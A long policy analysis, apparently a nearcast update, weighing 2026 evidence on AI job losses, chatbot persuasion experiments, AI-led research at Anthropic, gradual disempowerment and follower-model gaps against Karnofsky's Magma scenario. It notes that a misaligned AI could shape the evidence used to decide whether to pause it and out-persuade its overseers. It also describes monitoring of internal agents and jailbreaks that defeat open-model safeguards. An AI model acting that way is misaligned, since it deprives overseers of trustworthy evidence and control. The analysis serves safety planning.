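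Imports also grow when Americans want more of a product, and that change in demand might affect the two towns in other ways, so the economists isolated the part of the growth that came from China's increasing ability to export. They also allowed for differences in local industry, population and past voting.

Between 2002 and 2016, a heavily exposed congressional district (at the 75th percentile) became 13.2 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican than a lightly exposed one (at the 25th). This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than economists usually prefer. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, exposure instead made a liberal Democrat 21.5 points more likely to win. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both kinds of place.

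The effect on presidential elections was much smaller, about one percentage point of the vote. The effect on seats in Congress was larger because Republicans gained votes in close districts, where a few points decide who wins. Earlier research cited by Autor and colleagues found that representatives from exposed districts also became more likely to vote for bills restricting trade.

### Robots and votes

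*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) applied a similar method to robots. It scored each area by multiplying each industry's increase in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 by the industry's share of local jobs, then adding up the results. If 10% of an area's workers make cars, and carmakers added 12 robots per thousand workers, carmaking contributes 1.2 to the area's score.

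Areas that gained robots may have had other troubles at the same time, so the economists also calculated scores from the industries each area had in 1980. In their preferred estimate, which compares counties within the same state, each extra robot per thousand workers raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 1.3 points between 2012 and 2016. A second check, using robot adoption in ten European countries, is much weaker. With all the controls included, it gives an estimate of 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is compatible with no effect.

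Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had barely risen before the election. Autor and colleagues calculate that she would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both could be right, because Trump won each state by less than 0.8 points and a small shift in votes could have changed the winner. For the same reason, the calculations are weak evidence that robots or trade had a large effect on voting.

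In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. To separate the effect of robots from that of local conditions, they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries. Greater exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. It also left people less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

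A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to automation, since they may have already lost a factory job to a robot and moved to a shop. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by the same economists, therefore measures exposure using the jobs people would probably have held before automation. More exposed people were still more likely to support the radical right after the economists allowed for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation.

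### What people want when they hear about automation

Voting studies can't easily show whether people blamed automation for job losses. Survey experiments are better suited to this, because researchers can give information to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with those of the others. Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments on American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). The information convinced respondents that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

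In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik described layoffs to people and varied the stated cause, such as new technology, outsourcing or bad management. Demand for government action generally rose sharply, mostly for protection from imports. Bad management was the only cause that made people more willing to compensate the workers.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, when respondents probably pictured robot arms. A clerk who has watched a chatbot do their work may react differently. But there is little sign yet that views on AI policy differ by occupation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, reports a regression on 14,239 observations in which perceived risk from AI predicts people's answers but broad occupational group doesn't. This is only a correlation, and the groups are crude,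 with programmers and surgeons both counted as "professionals and managers".

### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, many of whom do the office work that AI is good at, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

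These figures make the job market look stronger than it is, because the labour force shrank by about a million over the year and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Analysts' reactions ranged from celebratory to alarmed, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The economist Dean Baker pointed out that net immigration is close to zero, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

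Announced job cuts also fell, to 692,510 from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, published by a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the cuts (21%), up 160% from a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data. In November the share was 28%, and the companies blaming AI now included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms.

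These are companies' explanations, and a chief executive might rather tell investors about automation than about weak sales. Some cuts are only planned. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. Even if every explanation were true, the cuts blamed on AI this year would amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

Workers report more job losses from AI than employers do. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three per cent of the country's 164 million workers would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023. Employers don't announce every layoff, and workers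 don't always know why they lost their jobs, so neither number is a good measure of displacement.

Careful studies mostly find harm among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the largest American payroll company. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for firm-wide problems, while experienced workers' employment held steady. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

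Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find work. They aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster, so slower hiring seems to be the explanation.

Other researchers have found no clear effect of AI on employment so far. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear effect in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

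These results conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu wouldn't count a graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a café as unemployed, but the Census paper would record the lower pay. Most likely, AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career but has not yet put many people out of work.

### The dispute over productivity and the proposals

Whether governments could afford to compensate workers depends partly on how much AI raises productivity. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise it by no more than 0.66% over ten years, because companies would find it worth automating only about 5% of tasks. AI can now do far more tasks than he assumed. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according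 to EconoTimes. But an office like that saves nothing until somebody reorganises it, which may be why individual workers' obvious gains are hard to find in national statistics.

Italo Colantone, one of the economists behind the European robot studies, sees a reason for optimism. He told Bocconi University that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that adopt robots tend to do well, so governments can in principle tax them to pay for redistribution. British history suggests that workers can wait a long time to share in the gains. Output per worker rose by 46% from 1780 to 1840, the classic period of the Industrial Revolution, while real wages rose by only 14%, according to estimates that Frey and colleagues cite.

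Politicians and companies have several proposals:

- **Taxes.** In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and for a 32-hour week without a pay cut. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government for redistribution.
- **Public stakes.** Sanders, like President Trump, favours partial government ownership of AI companies.
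- **Limits on automation.** American dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that keeps fully automated machinery out of their ports.
- **Reporting.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2025 to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI.
- **Training.** Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Xinhua that the new Democratic majority in Congress will probably propose job incentives and more training.

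The public has supported stronger measures for years, with little effect. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues quote, 85% of Americans favoured restricting machines to dangerous jobs, and 58% wanted a limit on how many jobs a business could replace with machines. Congress passed neither. The dockworkers achieved more because a small union could close the ports, and few of the young people AI is keeping out of office jobs have that kind of power. Anelli and co-authors also found that union membership fell in the European regions most exposed to robots, because jobs moved to industries with fewer unions.

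### The timing problem

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the US grew fastest in the years just after. Exposed districts became significantly more likely to elect Republicans only from 2010, nine years after China joined. That delay is three times as long as Magma's story.

The American robot study seems to show a much faster political response, since it links robots that companies installed between 2011 and 2015 to votes in 2016. But its main estimate relies on the industries each area had in 1980, and many old industrial areas had been losing jobs for decades. Trump's promise to bring back factory work may have appealed to voters there for that reason, regardless of how many robots arrived after 2011. Frey and colleagues control for manufacturing employment, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

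For labour politics to matter to Magma, job losses would have to mount much faster than they have so far. Raising unemployment from 4% to 6% would take about 3.4 million more unemployed people. In 2026, employers blamed AI for cuts at a rate of about 155,000 a year. At that rate, reaching 3.4 million would take 22 years, even if nobody who lost a job found another. Reaching it in two years would take eleven times as many cuts a year. If the cuts kept growing by 160% a year, the total would pass 3.4 million in the third year. This isn't a forecast, because most laid-off people find work and the monthly figures vary widely, from roughly 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November. But rapid growth could bring mass job loss just before Magma's story ends.

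Voters would also have to blame AI, and see it as a problem for people like them. Autor and colleagues think trade had such strong political effects because it hit particular towns and kinds of worker. AI's effects are spread across many cities and fall mostly on young adults, the age group least likely to vote. Reduced hiring is also harder to notice than a factory closure, and less likely to cause protests. However, young adults have become much more worried about AI since 2022, and they may blame it for job losses before economists confirm that it is the cause.

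Elections are also slow. If a wave of layoffs began in 2027, voters couldn't replace Congress until November 2028, and the new members would take office in January 2029. Politicians can act sooner if they fear losing, as the governors who paused data centres did. The quickest pressure would probably come from a strike by workers AI companies still need, such as the electricians who build data centres.

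If the reaction did come in time, the past record suggests that it would change who governs more than how anyone regulates the technology. Exposed areas in America and Europe moved towards nationalists, and more members of Congress voted for trade barriers, while companies went on installing robots. The main loss for Magma would be IAIA's informal authority over governments. Voters who trust their own government less, and elect people suspicious of foreign ones, are unlikely to give an international agency such authority. Training schemes and robot taxes would do little to help anyone inspect a dangerous model.

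A nearcast that starts from the labour market of late 2026 and lasts up to three years can therefore leave out job loss without changing most of its advice, as long as it doesn't depend entirely on IAIA. This would not hold on Forethought's turbocharged path, where mass job loss comes first, or after Magma deploys its system, because copies of it could displace more people in months than Chinese imports did in a decade. Magma would then need public support for its safety measures just as it became the country's most obvious cause of unemployment, so it should decide before deployment how quickly to sell the copies' labour and who will share in the proceeds.

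## Experiments and usage data on AI in governments, firms and public debate

By the time anyone builds transformative AI, weaker systems may have changed how people argue about politics and how an AI company makes decisions. Karnofsky's nearcast depends on both working roughly as they did in 2022. At the decisive moment, Magma's leaders have to weigh the evidence themselves, and IAIA has to persuade governments with good arguments.

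### How well chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that no model had tried to persuade, the average conversation moved ratings by 9.4 points.

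Tailoring the arguments to each person never added more than one point. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. The style of argument mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The models' claims were often wrong. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong. Instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims.

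This kind of persuasion doesn't require a leading company's best model. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most convincing of several possible replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) tested chatbots on real contests, including the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Chatbots arguing for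 right-wing candidates made more false claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects may not be the same in a real campaign.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with talented amateur persuaders found through a tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

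| Persuader | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI. Forty-three debaters then studied the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

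The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

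Most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from nothing. (After one month, roughly 40% of the effect had remained in the 2025 British study.)

Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, so a four-point shift in a rating does not imply a four-point shift in the vote.

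Whether these effects decide elections depends mostly on how many people talk to the AI. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have one conversation, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day, the average voter's rating would move by less than 0.1 points. Few people would spend 15 minutes in a political argument without being paid. The companies behind popular chatbots can reach far more people than a campaign can, because hundreds of millions use their products every week. Hackenburg and co-authors point out that these companies could tilt a debate by choosing which positions their models argue for. That gives a government one more reason to want control over a company like Magma.

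The experimental results are worse for IAIA than for any particular candidate. If the number of claims persuades people more than their accuracy does, a company that dislikes a recommendation can send officials many counterarguments at almost no cost, and IAIA's careful use of evidence will have less influence. IAIA could use the same tools, but it depends on trust and would risk losing it by using a system that gets 30% of its claims wrong.

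### Better forecasts

AI could also improve public decisions, and forecasting contests offer some evidence that it might. In the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete on equal terms, one bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place, the first time any AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

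Metaculus also compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals' lead was 20 points per question in spring 2025 and close to zero in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it was 0.26, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best models about level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

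A critic of that benchmark objects that forecasters can see a market price for some questions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Matching the market is still useful to a minister who would otherwise rely on a hunch, but Magma and its regulators mostly face questions that have no market.

The contest questions are also very different from Magma's problem. Typical ones are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. These are settled within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Questions like whether Magma's next model will deceive its makers are harder to score, and a government might learn the answer too late to benefit. Forecasting tools would be more useful for related questions, such as whether a rival will release a comparable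 model by June, which would help estimate Magma's lead.

### Who does the work at an AI company

The best figures on AI use inside an AI company come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) with later ones from KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* and from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

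| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (September) |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much (April to June) | Over 45 times as much (July to September) |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | 1% (March) | 26% (August) |

The first two rows make the change look larger than it is. Anthropic wrote in June that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 may also come partly from a change in measurement, since the first figure is for a "typical" engineer and the second is an average, which a few people running huge numbers of agents could raise. An earlier claim that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code was also misleading. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put AI's share of the code that engineers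 merged into the company's products closer to 50% at the time.

Estimates of the speed-up in research are much lower. Anthropic's August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, inferred from the eightfold rise in code that researchers were already more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with him. The two estimates could both be right, because a company's research can speed up less than its researchers do if they are waiting for computing power.

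The third row matters more for Magma because it concerns who directs the work. In August, Claude worked with people on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and was not fully autonomous in any of it. But about 30,000 agents were running on the main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 in total, or roughly 700 a day. Staff could perhaps review the blocked actions, but not the billion that the screening allowed.

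People still choose the goals. Anthropic expects them to stop writing code and only review it, and warns that they will become the bottleneck if Claude writes faster than they can read. The company already has Claude check proposed code changes, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public chatbot. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

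Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Because of that selection, and because the judge was also a Claude model, the improvement over five months is more informative than the 64%.

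This makes Karnofsky's picture of a few leaders making a few large decisions look less realistic. They could still decide whether to release a model, but by then they might be relying on experiments that AI designed and reviewed. If the AI is misaligned, some of the evidence about whether to pause comes from the system under suspicion, which may also be more persuasive than any colleague who disagrees with it.

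Karnofsky also assumes that Magma has not already built transformative AI without noticing. Anthropic told investors that its measurements arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. It added that it might "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress, a judgement based more on the models it expects to build than on those it has. Outsiders are worse placed to notice. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the company's model couldn't easily replace junior researchers.

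### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever tries to seize it. Economies, states and cultures have mostly served people, they think, partly because they couldn't run without them. Their argument can be put as a chain:

1. AI becomes able to do the work for which companies, governments and media now need people.
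2. Competition pushes organisations to hand over that work, including organisations whose leaders would rather not.
3. Once institutions no longer need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or audiences, they have less reason to look after them.
4. The institutions reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for favourable laws and favourable coverage, so voters can't use the state to fix the economy.
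5. People lose their influence for good, which could lead to an existential catastrophe.

The first two links are strong inside AI companies. Although Anthropic says it wants to keep humans in charge of developing its models, the share of research led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in five months. The labour statistics show that the links are much weaker so far in the wider economy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain centered on job loss, in which people who can't find work can no longer afford to live. This hasn't begun on any scale.

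Most of the evidence from 2026 counts against the third link. Governors of both parties paused data centres within months of voters turning against the projects. But those states still rely on their residents for taxes and votes. The argument is about what happens when they don't, so the example shows only that state governments haven't stopped responding to voters yet.

The evidence on the fourth link is mixed. Pro-AI groups spent heavily on the midterms but had trouble winning. The persuasion experiments suggest that this money could have more effect if it paid for conversations instead of advertisements, provided people were willing to have them. Nobody can test the fifth link early enough to do much about it.

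It is hardest to tell how much ministries, courts and armed forces rely on AI for decisions. Governments can publish lists of the AI systems they use, but a tool that summarises letters and one that recommends whom to refuse a benefit would each be one entry. It would be more useful to know how often officials overrule a system's advice, and whether that advice makes their decisions better or worse. In the RAND games, officials who had to rely on a developer's claims about its model had lost some control to a company before they handed any decision to AI.

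### Institutions that change slowly

Many people doubt that institutions will hand over control to AI quickly. An office has to rewrite its procedures, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before a new tool changes much. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

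*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to arguments like Kulveit's, that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Anthropic thinks a stall, perhaps from a lack of chips or electricity, is unlikely. Even if models never improve again, Anthropic expects major changes because companies have barely started to use the ones they have.

A nearcaster can reasonably leave out gradual disempowerment as a whole, because courts and ministries are unlikely to stop needing people within Magma's three years. That reason doesn't apply to what happens at Magma, because AI companies adopt AI faster than any other institutions. If they speed up while governments don't, an inspector who reads at the usual pace will face a company producing many times more documents than it did two years earlier.

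Karnofsky's advice on alignment still holds, but his deployment plan relies on leaders who understand what their company is doing, and Magma would have to work to maintain that understanding. It could have people who don't depend on the model repeat a sample of the safety experiments. It could also write down, while staff can still follow the work, which results would make it pause, because the leaders may later have to decide in a hurry after talking to a very convincing AI. Magma could do both internally, and both would be worthwhile whether or not politics changes. IAIA would need the results in a form that its own people can check, since a longer and better-argued report from Magma would no longer be much evidence.

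## Measurements of how far followers trail the leading developer

Magma has time for slow, independent checks on its safety work only if nobody else is about to release a similar system. Karnofsky assumes it has a lead of 6 to 24 months. Researchers have since measured how long real followers take to match the leader, and their late 2026 results range from almost no time to about seven months.

### How researchers measure a gap

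Researchers usually take a follower's score on a benchmark, a set of test tasks that is the same for every model, and count how many days earlier a leading model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a company's own service. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on the paper's chosen index when its weights came out on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and shrinks only when a follower releases a better model.

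The research group Epoch AI averages the gap over many days to smooth out short-term changes. By this measure, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. Epoch used a generous test, counting a follower as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the same data gave a gap of six months.

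The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers probably tune their models to the public tests. They can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, but an outside ranking put it behind that model, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

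Which developer leads can depend on the test. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering. The software score is probably more relevant to a nearcast about AI that automates research.

Extrapolating from these measurements is risky. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models 4.4 months behind closed models on the length of task they can complete. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. A trend line in Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), drawn on another index in the middle of the year, showed the gap closing on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

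### The gaps in late 2026

The leading closed developers are very close together. In October, Google's best model tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in early November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) listed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models, roughly level with each other.

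Open-weight models trail by more, especially in hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model was four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

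| Follower | What the test measured | Gap behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | General ability | Roughly none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | General ability | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General ability | 177 days |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

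In one case, a follower appeared to match a leading model's cyber skills within about five months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. In May its chief executive said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Five months after the announcement, Anthropic's own staff judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar strengths (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to call its model dangerous, but Epoch separately found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

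Public scores probably understate the leader's advantage, because companies don't always release their best models. Epoch lists this as a limitation of its estimate. Followers hold models back too, though usually for less time. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for the end of the month, so it had the model for at least two weeks before anyone could download it. Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased models are.

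### Whether Magma could still wait

Most of these gaps are shorter than the six-month delay that Karnofsky takes as his minimum. This doesn't refute him, because he allowed the delay to come from rivals being about as cautious as Magma as well as from Magma's lead over them.

With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this close, a company in Magma's position could wait six months only if the others were cautious enough to wait too. Even if they all did, open-weight developers would match the last closed release in three to seven months, and the delay would end when one of them published its model. Karnofsky's condition now depends on the behaviour of several companies in at least two countries, including some that have built their business on giving models away.

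### How followers catch up

What happens to the gap while Magma waits depends on how the followers have been closing it.

Much of what followers use is public knowledge. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model to Moonshot scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments, and estimates the gap at 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9. Magma can stop publishing new methods, but followers would keep improving with those already published throughout its delay.

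Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Chinese companies do this with American models, and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly trained its first model partly on the outputs of an older version of Kimi, a Chinese model. Distillation needs access to the leader's answers, so Magma can prevent it by keeping its new system in-house. It is the only way of catching up that delaying a release blocks without further measures.

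Researchers also take what they know to new employers. California, where several of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. A long delay gives people more time to leave, and those who think it is pointless may leave first.

Theft of a model can shrink a lead of any length to almost nothing, as it does in *AI 2027*. Theft also becomes more likely the longer a finished model stays on Magma's servers. So a company that plans to delay release needs better security than one that plans to release quickly, and needs it in place before training ends.

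Finally, a follower can add computing power during Magma's delay by buying or building more chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair its safeguards or switch the model off. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses all these options once the weights are public, because anyone can copy the files and run them on a private machine. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but users who have the weights can often reverse it.

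Safeguards on recent open models have been weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

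IAIA can order a company to stop serving a dangerous model, or ask a government to force it to, but once people have downloaded the model's weights, no single company can shut it down. IAIA would have to act before the release, so it would need to know which open-weight developers were close to matching Magma.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that there was no longer much point in debating whether to hold such models back. That seems too strong, because defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during its head start. Finding vulnerabilities is only the first step in fixing them, but this is roughly how Karnofsky wants Magma to use its safe systems, and it suggests that even a five-month lead can be useful if defenders are ready when it begins.

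### China's laboratories

Much of the pressure against Magma's delay would come from China, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are based. Whether these companies would wait depends partly on the Chinese government.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Beijing as steering Chinese AI companies. The companies have to register their models, and officials can also influence them through security reviews, data rules, government purchases, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. Beijing therefore has little need to seize a company, and a takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the work. The article expects harder measures only in cases such as a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI incident, or a company that becomes indispensable and resists guidance. It also says there is no evidence that the Chinese laboratories are deeply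 involved in military work.

For a nearcast, this means China's followers could become more cautious quite suddenly. A government that can steer companies could tell them to keep their weights private, whereas a private company like Magma could only ask. Z.ai has already shown a small sign of caution without any known order, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for a time and citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was a first for a Chinese laboratory, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The weights were later released, and Anthropic's tests of the safeguards were not reassuring.

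Beijing could just as easily tell its companies to speed up. The Cairo Review warns that each government interprets the other's oversight of AI companies as preparation for war. If American officials joined Magma's project to help keep it safe, Chinese officials might think it was a weapons programme.

### Threats of sabotage

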